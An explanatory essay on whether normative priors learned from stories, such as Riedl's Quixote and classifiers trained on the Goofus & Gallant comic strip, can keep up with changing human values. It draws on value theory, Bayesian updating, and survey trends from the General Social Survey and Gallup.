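# Can a fixed prior learned from stories capture human values that change?

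## What is a learned prior, and what would it mean for one to capture human values?

Value alignment research tries to make AI agents act in accordance with human values. Nobody has managed to write those values down as a complete set of rules, so researchers usually have machines learn them from examples, which some researchers take from stories. These researchers train a model on short descriptions of proper and improper behaviour, then use it to bias an agent towards proper behaviour. They call the model a prior, which in statistics means the probabilities a learner starts from before seeing the evidence.

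Suppose someone trains a prior of this sort on American children's stories from the 1950s in which fathers go to work and mothers look after the children. The system then receives a sentence about a father who has quit his job to stay at home with his small children, and it labels his behaviour improper. That label may accurately describe what many people thought in 1955, but it is out of date in a town where many fathers now do the same. It is useful advice to the father only if the people of 1955 were right.

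Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed using stories in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. They hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) argued that humanity has no user manual that a programmer could scan in, but every society has its collected fiction, from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree to films about saving the world, and the protagonists mostly act out their culture's values. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, described what is learned from stories as a prior.

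The objection to a fixed prior is that values change. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that alignment research has to move beyond static and singular conceptions of values, because the values designers embed in a system will come to differ from those people currently hold. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) warn that misaligned systems may reinforce outdated values. Neither paper singles out stories, but a corpus of stories is static too, since its contents don't change after someone collects it.

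### Values, norms, attitudes and preferences

McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a machine should be aligned with. We need to distinguish them here because they change at very different speeds.

A value is what a person or group holds to be good or important. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the alignment literature, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life (Steinert, 2023, *Psychology and Value*). In *Understanding values*, Schwartz distinguishes values from norms and attitudes because values apply across situations. A norm is a group's shared expectation about how its members should behave in a kind of situation. An attitude is a stated judgement on a particular question, such as a survey answer,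 and researchers use attitudes as evidence of values. A preference is a person's ranking of the options in front of them, and it can change by the next day.

In the father's case, caring for children is a value. The expectation that fathers earn the money while mothers do the caring is a norm. A neighbour who tells an interviewer that a man belongs at work is expressing an attitude. The father's wish to be at home this year rather than take a job in sales is a preference. Confusing these leads to errors. Tzeng and Dignum describe a person who cares about the environment but drives to work in a storm, then makes up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. A system that drew its conclusions from that one morning would mistake the effect of the weather for a change in values.

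A norm can also change completely while the value behind it survives. The journal version of *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of duelling. Men once fought duels because this was the appropriate response to a threat to their honour. People still understand honour as a value, but they practise it differently, and in many countries a duel would now be a crime.

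Milton Rokeach, whose work Schwartz built on, thought that all people share the same 36 values and differ only in how they rank them. The philosopher Max Scheler went further and thought that the ranking of the main categories of value is also universal and unchanging. If either is close to right, a fixed prior at least has something fixed to represent, although on Rokeach's view that would be only the list of values, and each person's ranking would still have to be learned.

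Values this abstract give little guidance on particular cases. In Tzeng and Dignum's example of a polluting factory, one person defends the factory because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both argue from the same value. Similarly, "care for your children" was as good a value in 1955 as it is now, but it doesn't determine whether a father does well to stay at home. That depends on the norm, which has changed. This matters for story-trained systems because they learn norms first. Frazier and colleagues define normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to expected societal norms and contracts. Their model learns to recognise that behaviour, so it captures the underlying values only indirectly, if at all.

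### Prior, evidence and posterior

A learner with a prior has a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. When evidence arrives, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This procedure is called Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are called the posterior.

Take a learner that has to find out whether a certain town accepts fathers who stay at home. It has two hypotheses: the town accepts them, or the town disapproves. Suppose that in an accepting town 80 per cent of residents would speak well of such a father, and that in a disapproving town 30 per cent would. The 1950s stories have left the learner with a probability of only 5 per cent for acceptance. It asks one resident at random, who approves. Then:

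$$P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{approval})=\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.3}=\frac{0.04}{0.325}\approx 0.12$$

One approving answer raises the learner's probability of acceptance from 5 to 12 per cent. If the residents answer independently, three approvals in a row raise it to 50 per cent and six raise it to 95 per cent, so six approving interviews are enough to overcome a strongly old-fashioned starting point. If the stories had left the learner with a probability of exactly zero for acceptance, no number of interviews would help, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

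A prior can be learned, because it only has to come before the evidence at hand, not before all learning. The posterior that a learner reaches after the stories is the prior it brings to the town.

Frazier and colleagues use the word "prior" more loosely than a statistician would. Their model is a classifier that labels the behaviour in a single sentence as normative or non-normative, and it has no explicit list of hypotheses. The labels bias an agent towards some actions before it has learned anything about its new task. A model trained on examples of proper and improper behaviour and used in this way is a normative prior. The statistical meaning of "prior" is still a good guide to what can go wrong with one.

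### What "fixed" can mean

People who argue about fixed priors can have quite different machines in mind.

A fixed prior can mean a frozen model, which is a learned model of values that its operators apply without updating. In the example, the frozen model puts acceptance at 5 per cent both before the first interview and after the six-hundredth, because the operators never update it on the interviews.

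Another is an updated prior, which is fixed only as a starting point. The learner in the calculation above has this kind of prior. Its 5 per cent reflects its history, and new evidence can overturn it.

The least familiar kind is a prior over change, whose hypotheses describe how values move with time and circumstance rather than which values hold now. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about the town (the numbers are again invented). In the first, the share of residents who approve of stay-at-home fathers was 5 per cent in 1955 and never changes. In the second, it starts at the same level and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 75 per cent in 2025. A learner that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half expects an approval rate of 40 per cent in 2025, even if it has heard from no residents since 1955. The prior is the same as it was in 1955, but its prediction has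 risen from 5 to 40 per cent because the prediction depends on the date.

Frazier and colleagues leave room for both a frozen model and an updated one. They write that a strong prior might replace imitation learning, in which an agent copies human demonstrations, or, "more likely", make it easier for an imitation learner to align itself. The first use would keep the model frozen, while the second, which they plainly favour, would update it as the agent learned from people. They also suggest that if somebody corrupted an agent's prior by swapping the labels for good and bad behaviour, the agent might recover after seeing enough demonstrations of normative conduct.

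They did not build a prior over change, and their choice of data shows why one would be hard to get. The stories came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well. Because the strip's conventions had "evolved greatly" over its run, they kept only the strips from 1995 to 2017. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same range of years so that the corpus matches recent societal norms. Leaving out the old strips is sensible for a frozen model or a starting point, but those strips were also the collection's best record of how its conventions had changed. To learn the pattern of change, a learner needs dated examples from several periods, including periods whose norms its designers reject.

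Whether a fixed prior can capture changing values therefore depends on which kind of prior is meant, and the following sections treat each kind separately. A frozen model cannot follow change, so the only questions are how quickly it becomes outdated and whether anyone notices. How well an updated prior follows change depends on what evidence the learner receives and how much weight it gives that evidence. A prior over change is useful only to the extent that values change in regular ways, which they may not.

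### Time, place and situation

The complaint that values are not fixed also conflates several kinds of variation. The verdict on the father may differ between 1955 and today, or between two countries today. It may also differ between two houses on the same street, if one father is at home because his child is ill and the other because he no longer wants to support anyone.

McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues call all such variation "value dynamism" and sort it by speed. The fastest kind happens between one decision and the next. For example, a care robot may have to prioritize different values with a patient than with the patient's family in the next room. Users' goals change more slowly, as when someone who used social media for entertainment decides to protect their mental health instead. The values of a whole society change most slowly, over years, decades or centuries.

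The care robot's case probably isn't a change in values, since the same values apply in both rooms and the circumstances differ. A model that never changes can in principle handle this if its input includes the circumstances. Frazier and colleagues concede that their model has no access to context outside the sentence it is classifying. This is a serious gap in the model's input, and it would exist even if values had not changed since 1955.

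Differences between societies call for more data or more models. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus reflects Western and specifically American values, and they propose retraining on comparable material from elsewhere. Riedl has said that different cultures will need different agents, according to *Session 8*, the National Academies' summary of a talk he gave. The summary also records the question of who decides what each agent reads. Tzeng and Dignum worry about agents designed for a highly individualist society being deployed in a collectivist one. These problems are difficult and partly political, but the missing evidence exists today and people could collect it. Change over time is a different problem because nobody can yet collect the children's stories of 2060.

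### Describing values and guiding action

"Capture" is also ambiguous. A model can capture a group's values by describing them correctly, so that its labels match what members of the group would say. In a more ambitious sense, it captures human values if an agent acting on it acts rightly. The 1950s model may describe the values of 1955 very well. If it had labeled the stay-at-home father's behavior as good, it would have described its own time less accurately, but most people who now think well of such fathers would say that it gave better guidance.

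In AI alignment, McKinlay and colleagues similarly separate the normative problem of deciding which values a system should follow from the technical problem of getting the system to follow them. They observe that the field has worked mostly on the technical problem. Building a model that perfectly followed the values of 1955 would solve the technical problem for those values, but it would not settle whether a system should follow them.

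Story-based training aims to be descriptive. Riedl's example, in remarks reproduced on the discussion site GreaterWrong, is an agent tasked with bringing home a drug. Stealing the drug takes the fewest steps, so an agent that optimizes only for efficiency might steal it. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, instead earns a reward whenever it does something similar to what happens in the stories. Riedl said that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating what it was given. Stories with admirable thieves would presumably train it to steal. The agent acts well to the extent that the stories depict people acting well, and the training doesn't check whether they do.

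A remaining fear is that such systems will cause value lock-in, a state in which a society's values are so entrenched that later experience and argument no longer revise them. A frozen model would cause lock-in only if its verdicts shaped what people themselves think, or if institutions depended on it so heavily that nobody could replace it. Otherwise, people could discard it when it went out of date, as they could a household gadget that disapproves of stay-at-home fathers. Because of the second possibility, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues advise designers against letting such systems become too ingrained in any process, and they point to the many legacy computer systems that modern societies still run on.

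Oddly, lock-in would look like success by the descriptive standard. A society that had stopped revising its values would be the easiest to model, and a frozen model that was accurate when revision stopped would stay accurate.

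## What does a prior learned from stories contain?

Researchers have built several priors from stories since 2016, and all of them reflect the researchers' decisions as well as values from the stories. The researchers chose the storytellers or the years of publication, removed offensive plots and decided how much disagreement to allow. These decisions matter for whether such a prior can keep up with changing values, because the researchers often brought the material up to date themselves.

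### Stories told to order

Quixote, the system that Riedl and Harrison presented in 2016, learned from crowdsourced stories rather than novels. According to the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016), it built on Riedl's earlier system, Scheherazade, which gathers story plots from people on the internet and assembles them into appropriate sequences of actions. Suppose several people describe a trip to the pharmacy. In one account, the customer hands over a prescription, waits and pays. In another, the pharmacist has run out of the drug and sends the customer elsewhere. The system merges the accounts into a branching tree of plot points, in which each path is an acceptable way for the errand to go.

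Quixote's reward for imitating the stories comes from this tree. The agent earns points when its action matches the next plot point on its path, so it earns none along the way for a theft that no storyteller described. *Learning from Stories*, a companion paper, tested this in a small grid world called Pharmacy World. Its experiments included stories with events that had no clear counterpart in the grid, which is a harder case because the agent can't earn points for those events.

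In *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, a 2016 Science Friday interview, Riedl said that people who tell even very simple stories tend to tell the computer what should happen, so their characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. When the presenter suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would come from "whomever we choose to tell the stories".

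If pharmacies changed their customs, researchers could update a reward built this way by asking a new group of people for new stories. But each collection covers only one kind of errand. *Story Shaping* (2023), later work in the same line, also rewards an agent for how it carries out a particular task. An agent needs something more general to behave decently in situations nobody has described.

### A classifier trained on a comic strip

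Frazier and colleagues wanted existing stories that conveyed general judgements about behaviour. They chose the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* because they could label behaviour by character, with Gallant's actions counted as normative and Goofus's as non-normative. They took 1,387 sentences from the strip and trained several models to tell the two boys' behaviour apart. The best model correctly classified 90.8 per cent of sentences from strips it had not seen.

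They then tested the models on examples from summaries of science fiction stories and from *Plotto*, a catalogue of plot situations that William Wallace Cook published in 1928 for writers short of ideas. Without further training, the best accuracy fell to 74.1 per cent on *Plotto* and 73.1 per cent on the science fiction. After some training on each source, it rose to 83.8 and 87.4 per cent respectively. Some of what the models learned from the strip therefore carries over to adult fiction, but even the best models got about one example in four wrong before the extra training.

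*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) cites higher accuracies, 83 and 85 per cent, for transfer to the two new kinds of text without further training, but doesn't explain them. The 83 is probably the 83.8 per cent that the earlier paper reports for *Plotto* after further training, with the decimal cut off. The 85 matches no accuracy in the earlier paper's tables. The reliable figures for models without further training are 74 and 73 per cent.

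The classifier also learned from text outside the strip. The strongest models started from BERT and XLNet, language models already trained on very large collections of English text. The 1,387 sentences about two boys are too few to teach a model English, so the meanings the classifier attaches to words like "steal" and "share" come mostly from that earlier training, which may have passed on some attitudes as well.

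### Using the classifier to steer an agent

To influence behaviour, the classifier's labels have to enter an agent's choices, and the 2021 paper was the first to try this with the *Goofus & Gallant* model. The agents were reinforcement learners, which find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They acted in three small worlds made of text:

- In Playground World, the agent has to put on its sports gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or annoy them, neither of which the task requires.
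- In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is the short way. Doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender takes longer.
- In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns reward for stamping forms. Each time it helps a customer or colleague, it loses the chance of reward for one form.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues tried three ways of combining the task with the norms. For each action, the classifier produces one score for "normative", $L_{\text{norm}}$, and one for "non-normative", $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$. The first method multiplies the task reward by $L_{\text{norm}}$, and the second multiplies it by the difference between the two scores. The third, policy shaping, leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's ranking of its options at the moment of choice. If the agent has given action $a$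 the score $L_a$, the new score is

$$L'_a = L_a\times(L_{\text{norm}}-L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk scores stamping a form at 2 and helping a customer at 1.5, while the classifier's difference is 0.5 for stamping and 1 for helping. Multiplying them lowers stamping to 1 and leaves helping at 1.5, so the clerk becomes more likely to help. The printed formula behaves oddly when both factors are negative. An action that the agent scores at −2 and the classifier at −1 comes out at +2, which makes it more attractive than before.

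In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent learned to earn the full task reward. The ordinary agent, which had no classifier, came to prefer the violent solution to the robbery because it was shorter. The two agents with altered rewards chose the peaceful solution almost every time, and the policy-shaping agent chose it more than half the time.

Clerk World was harder because helping people meant losing forms. The ordinary agent and the agents with altered rewards all stopped helping. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues suggest that the bonus for good conduct was too small to make up for the lost forms. Judging by their formulas, a simpler reason is that helping earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by the classifier's score still gives zero. Only policy shaping kept the clerk helpful. With it, the agent was two to six times as normative as the alternatives and earned about 40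 per cent of the best observed task score.

These results show that a normative prior can change what an agent does, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by recognising good conduct. The paper lists the classifier's average scores for each action across three descriptions written by crowd workers. Annoying teammates scored 0.345 for normative and 0.218 for non-normative. Making fun of others and shooting the robbers also scored higher for normative than for non-normative. Walking south scored 0.279 for normative and 0.365 for non-normative, so the classifier rated it worse than annoying a teammate. The classifier did rate beating the informant as more non-normative than normative, but only by 0.290 to 0.266.

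How the actions were worded also made a large difference. In Superhero World, an agent strongly preferred peaceful actions under two of the three sets of descriptions but mixed peaceful and violent ones under the third, although the actions were the same in all three.

There is also some reason to doubt the measure of success. In Playground World, about 40 per cent of the counted actions of the agents that did best were normative. But the paper defines normative actions as all available actions outside the shortest solution, except those that make the main task fail. Taken literally, this would include annoying a teammate.

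The classifier stayed frozen, so it was never trained on the new worlds and no agent could correct it. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues present this as a convenience, since anyone could swap in a classifier trained on another society's norms without changing the rest of the system. They also warn that what was once normative may not be in a modern society. Their method would steer an agent just as readily with a classifier trained on strips from the 1950s.

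### What the builders took out

No such classifier exists, because Frazier and colleagues left those strips out. They date the start of *Goofus & Gallant* to 1940, but the 2025 corpus paper by Al Nahian and colleagues gives 1946, when the magazine *Highlights for Children* began. According to Troy Media's *Nearly 80 years after its creation, Goofus and Gallant still spark debate*, the founders of *Highlights* had co-edited another magazine, *Children's Activities*, from 1940 to 1946. This may explain the earlier date. On either date, starting in 1995 leaves out about half a century of lessons.

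*Plotto* needed more filtering. Frazier and colleagues cut its 1,462 items to 900 by removing overtly racist and misogynistic events, among others. Five people then rated each item, and the researchers dropped those on which more than one rater dissented, leaving 555, or 38 per cent of the original items. The science fiction set shrank from 4,592 items to 800 and then to 445, fewer than one in ten.

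Dropping the disputed items makes sense for a test, since a test needs right answers. But it has a side effect that matters for changing values. Suppose a share $p$ of the public would call some action improper and the raters are a random sample. The chance that at least four of the five agree, so that the item survives, is

$$p^5+5p^4(1-p)+5p(1-p)^4+(1-p)^5$$

An item survives about 98 per cent of the time if 95 per cent of people think the action improper, but only 37.5 per cent of the time if people are evenly divided, and its label then depends on which raters happened to take part. A norm that moves from broad disapproval to broad approval must pass through a period when people are divided. In the invented town of the previous section, approval of stay-at-home fathers rose from 5 to 75 per cent, and a rating exercise held halfway through would probably have excluded the question. A collection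 filtered this way therefore contains the least information about the norms that are changing.

The filter left only cases that nearly all raters found clear. The untrained models were wrong on about a quarter of these, and nobody measured how they did on the disputed ones. The filter was not applied to the comic strips, whose labels came from the characters.

It is doubtful that the stories alone supplied the values. The researchers applied their own judgement that some of the 1928 plots were misogynistic when they decided which stories were fit to teach from. The strip was also written and edited by adults at a children's magazine, whose job is to decide what children ought to learn.

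People can still learn from stories that someone else has selected, as children do from books their parents choose. Recognising a repellent plot is far easier than writing down every rule it breaks, so a few hours of sorting can get a great deal of detail out of the stories that remain. Stories therefore save labour, but they aren't an independent source of values. If norms change again, the curators have to notice and sort the stories again.

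### Value labels from GPT-4o

For the 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues tried to identify which value each strip teaches, because the labels "normative" and "non-normative" are coarse. They started with an existing list of 54 values and cut it to 27 by running a trained model over the strips to see which values it found. Then they asked crowd workers from English-speaking countries to pick the three values that best fitted each of 400 examples, with three workers per example.

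The workers often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Al Nahian and colleagues found that values meant different things to different workers and that one action could fit several values. This variation tells us something about values, but it spread the labels too thinly for training a classifier, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to get more consistent ones.

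GPT-4o received a description of each scene, was told whether the action followed or violated social norms, and named the two values most at stake. The researchers asked it each question five times and kept the most frequent answers. Human reviewers checked 100 of the results and accepted at least one of the two values in 93 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent. But the reviewers judged GPT-4o's suggestions rather than choosing from the full list, and it is easier to accept a plausible suggestion than to arrive at the same answer alone.

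Models trained on the corpus did well at telling good conduct from bad, with the best text model reaching 94 per cent. A sentiment model reached only 62 per cent, so the classifier was not just detecting positive or negative sentiment. But on the smaller set of examples that came with pictures, the best text-only model reached 73 per cent. It had 655 training sentences instead of 832, which seems too small a difference to explain the drop, and the paper does not explain it. Naming the value was harder still, and the classifier matched GPT-4o's first choice 53 per cent of the time and one of its two choices 75 per cent.

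In one of the sentences the models had trouble with, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and that he is sorry. A single label can't express both that breaking the camera was bad and that admitting it was good.

The value labels in this corpus are therefore GPT-4o's interpretation of what American children's comics teach, chosen from a list that another model had shortened. If GPT-4o's labels reflect the standards in its training data, a later model might label the same strips differently.

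### Why stories are a skewed sample

Even an uncurated library would give a distorted picture of a society's norms, because people don't tell stories about a representative sample of behaviour. Stories dwell on lies, thefts and betrayals because people keeping their promises makes a poor plot. *Goofus & Gallant* includes bad conduct by design, since it pairs good conduct with bad.

The effect on a classifier can be large. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time about proper and improper actions alike. If half of all actions are improper, as they roughly are in the strip, then 90 per cent of the actions it flags really are improper. Now put it in an office where 2 per cent of actions are improper. The share of its warnings that are correct becomes

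$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1}\approx0.16$$

About five in six warnings would be false alarms, even though the classifier detects misconduct as well as before. Its builders can correct for this only if they know how common misconduct is in the new setting, which they can't learn from stories.

Stories also leave out whatever everyone takes for granted. For example, a story about a trip to the pharmacy won't mention that the customer didn't damage the shelves. Ordinary neutral acts are missing too. *Goofus & Gallant* has no third character who does neutral things such as walking across a room, and the classifier has no neutral label, which may be why it gave such strange scores to walking south. Riedl's method of asking people to describe dull errands partly remedies this, because it draws out steps that a novelist would skip.

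Stories also often show a protagonist acting well by breaking rules that most people should follow. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and language models to state the moral of plot summaries, including one of a Dutch crime novel. A Dutch reader concluded that "Justice sometimes operates outside the legal system." Gemini, Google's language model, answered in Portuguese that doing justice sometimes means breaking the rules. Both are fair readings of the novel, but they are alarming as general guidance for an agent with a task to finish.

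Stories also outlast the norms in them. The lecture slides *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (Harrison, 2024) follow the heading "Stories Often Encode Morality" with examples dated from 2000 BC to the twentieth century. People still read many old stories whose customs they would not accept in their own lives, so a story's continued popularity is poor evidence that they still accept its norms.

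### What a story offers that a list of rules does not

The best reason to use stories despite all this is that they show why people behave as they do. A rule may forbid stealing medicine, but a story can also show that the next customer needed it, that the thief was desperate, and what happened to both of them. An agent that could learn from this would have some basis for deciding what to do when circumstances changed and the rule no longer fitted.

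Stories also help where demonstrations fall short. An agent that learns by watching people sees what they do, but it seldom learns how important it is that they avoid doing something else. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues make this point in favour of their prior, and add that demonstrations for every new task are slow and expensive to collect. Fiction contains many examples of people doing what they should not, and it usually shows the consequences.

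Stories record dissent, which is their most important advantage for capturing values that change. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Nora Helmer's husband tells her that her duties are to him and their children. She replies that she has duties to herself, and leaves. The play contains the norm of its time, an objection to it and the reasons on both sides. A survey taken in Norway that year would have recorded the majority's opinion but given little sign of how it would change.

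Existing methods discard most of this. If the play were cut into sentences for a classifier, it would yield an item like "She left her husband and children", with one label. Five raters in 1879 would have marked it improper, and five raters today might disagree so much that it would be dropped. Nora's argument wouldn't appear in the data in either case. *Goofus & Gallant* has even less argument to discard, since Goofus never explains himself. The case for stories is therefore stronger than the case for existing story-trained priors, and it depends on learners that can follow a whole plot and the arguments in it.

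### The same story read by different people

Language models can now take in a whole plot, and Wu and Piper tested what morals they identify in one. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages, which produced 196 texts. For each text, three people fluent in the language and living in a matching region wrote down the moral, for a total of 588 morals. The researchers replaced about 12 per cent of the answers because they looked too much like the output of a language model. They then gave the same texts to seven language models and told them to answer as a native of the country in question.

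To compare the morals, Wu and Piper used programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers and measure how closely two lists point in the same direction, where a score of 1 means they point exactly the same way. Morals from two people who read the same story in the same language scored 0.43 on average, compared with about 0.42 for people who read it in different languages. The effect of sharing a language was tiny, at 0.011 in the main text, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.054), and 0.010 in the appendix, with much stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.005). Readers disagreed a good deal about what a story teaches, but most of the disagreement was between individuals and had little to do with language or country.

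A moral by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 was more similar to a typical human answer (0.47) than another person's moral from the same language was (0.43). But the models repeated themselves more than people did. Across languages, morals for the same story had a similarity score of 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Gemini, compared with 0.42 for people. For the Dutch crime novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". Some of this repetition is expected, because the comparison is between one model answering 14 times and 14 different people, and a single person would repeat themselves too. But the models were instructed to give 14 different points of view, and they largely failed to do so.

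In a further survey with 2,100 judgements on pairs of morals, people preferred GPT-4o's moral to the human one in every kind of comparison. They also slightly preferred morals by people from their own region to morals from elsewhere. Wu and Piper then used language models to sort the morals by Schwartz's ten basic values. The model-written morals overrepresented values that were already common among people, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism.

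A prior that a model like GPT-4o extracted from stories would thus contain lessons that most readers accept and underrepresent minority readings. It would summarize present values reasonably well but be worse at following change, because a reading that few people share today may be the one that spreads. Wu and Piper show how readings can differ with Aesop's fable of the ant who works all summer and refuses to feed the idle grasshopper. One reader learns that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. If a society moved from the first reading to the second, the text of the fable would stay the same, and a prior that stored only the first moral would not reflect the change.

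GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the leading models, and newer ones may vary their answers more. Wu and Piper's readers were also all alive at the same time, so the small differences between countries don't show how much a reader in 1955 would have disagreed with one today.

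## How much do values differ between societies and change over time?

A prior learned from stories goes out of date only as fast as society changes, and repeated surveys are the best available measure of that speed. Survey organisations ask a new sample of people the same question every few years. The answers show people's attitudes, so they are indirect evidence of norms and values. Some American attitudes have barely changed in fifty years, while others have shifted by fifty percentage points.

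### Placing countries on a map

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and morals. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to ten of its questions to make a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much people care about religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

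Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, rebuilt the map from individual answers so that they could test language models against it. The ten questions yield 13 variables, because one question asks people to pick the most important qualities for children to learn, and four of those qualities count separately. Some questions have a 10-point scale and others a 4-point scale, so the researchers first standardised the answers. A country's position on an axis is then the average

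$$D=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of variables on the axis, $x_j$ is the country's average answer, $\mu_j$ is the average of all respondents in all countries and $\sigma_j$ measures how widely their answers spread. The sign $s_j$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a higher score always means more secular-rational or more self-expressive.

Averaging makes countries easy to compare, but it hides some changes. If a country's people became more accepting of abortion and prouder of their nation, the two changes could cancel out and the country would stay where it was on the first axis.

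The survey also has gaps. Daryani and colleagues found that missing answers cluster around politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept these countries in the sample because dropping them would have biased it towards places where people can speak freely.

### Fifty years of one question

Researchers have surveyed values in the United States for longer and more often. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972 and tries to keep its question wording the same. One question, quoted in NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (2011), asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all.

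| Year | "Not wrong at all" | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% | Face to face |
| 1976 | 16% | Face to face |
| 1987 | 12% | Face to face |
| 1990 | 13% | Face to face |
| 1993 | 22% | Face to face |
| 2000 | 29% | Face to face |
| 2010 | 42% | Face to face |
| 2016 | 52% | Face to face |
| 2018 | 57% | Face to face |
| 2021 | 62% | Web |
| 2022 | 61% | Mixed |
| 2024 | 55% | Mixed |

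The shares up to 2022 come from the raw counts in *homosex*, a documentation page for the question, and exclude people who said they didn't know or gave no answer. *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives 43 per cent for 2010 and 61 per cent for 2021, each one percentage point away from the share based on raw counts, probably because it weights respondents to match the population.

Acceptance hardly rose in the first 17 years, and even fell by four points between 1976 and 1987. It then rose by nine points in three years and kept rising, with small interruptions, for almost three decades. A model frozen in 1973 would therefore have been off by only two points in 1990, while one frozen in 2000 would have been off by 13 points by 2010 and 33 by 2021.

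By 2024 the error of the model frozen in 2000 would have shrunk to 26 points. A model frozen in 2018 would also have been closer to the 2024 figure than one frozen in 2021. More recent data usually makes a model more accurate, but not when attitudes reverse.

The effect of a change in opinion also depends on the model's output. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier gives each action a single label, so a slow change doesn't affect its accuracy until the majority changes sides. The share of people answering "not wrong at all" passed half between the 2014 and 2016 surveys. A label that matched the majority in 2014 would have contradicted it in 2016, even though the share moved only about three points.

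### The move to the web and the fall after 2022

The survey's last three readings are harder to interpret because NORC changed how it collected them. According to its *What's New in 2024*, NORC interviewed people face to face until 2018, used a web questionnaire during the pandemic in 2021, and combined web, face-to-face and telephone interviews in 2022 and 2024. NORC tells users that changes in these years may reflect real changes in opinion, the new methods, or both.

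Changing a survey's method can alter who answers as well as what they say. *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* (Schnabel, Bock and Hout, 2024) reports that the response rate fell to 17 per cent when the survey went online. The most religious people were especially likely to be missing, which made it look as if American religion had suddenly collapsed. Many people who object to same-sex relations do so on religious grounds, so the 62 per cent recorded in 2021 may also be too high.

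Mixed surveys still have this problem. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024 with the results for 2016 to 2018. The face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the older results on 70 per cent of the questions, and the web answers were closer on 30 per cent. The pattern remained after an adjustment for demographic differences. The web answers aren't necessarily less accurate, because opinions may have changed after 2018.

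NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) describes a somewhat reassuring experiment from 2022. NORC offered some households the web questionnaire first and others a face-to-face interview first, and the two groups gave equivalent results. But NORC explains that interviewers then visited people who had ignored the web questionnaire, so each group included both web and face-to-face responses. The experiment therefore shows that the order of the offers made little difference, but not that a web-only survey like that of 2021 would have given the same results.

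None of this readily explains the fall from 61 to 55 per cent between 2022 and 2024, because NORC used the same design in both years. About 2,250 people gave one of the four answers in 2022. If a similar number did so in 2024, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three or four points. The mix of people who chose to answer online may have shifted a little, but much of the fall is probably real.

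A separate poll that asked a different question also supports this. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022. It dropped to 64 per cent in 2023 and was 62 per cent in May 2026. Among Republicans, the share fell 21 points from its 2022 peak. It fell eight points among independents and hardly changed among Democrats.

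The change is less one-sided in the General Social Survey, where acceptance fell by seven points among Republicans and five among Democrats between 2021 and 2024, though the change of method affects this comparison. It also fell in every age group, including from 79 to 69 per cent among people under 30. Nobody can tell yet whether this is a pause or the start of a long decline. Acceptance is still more than four times as high as it was in 1990, but three years of Gallup polls since the drop show no recovery.

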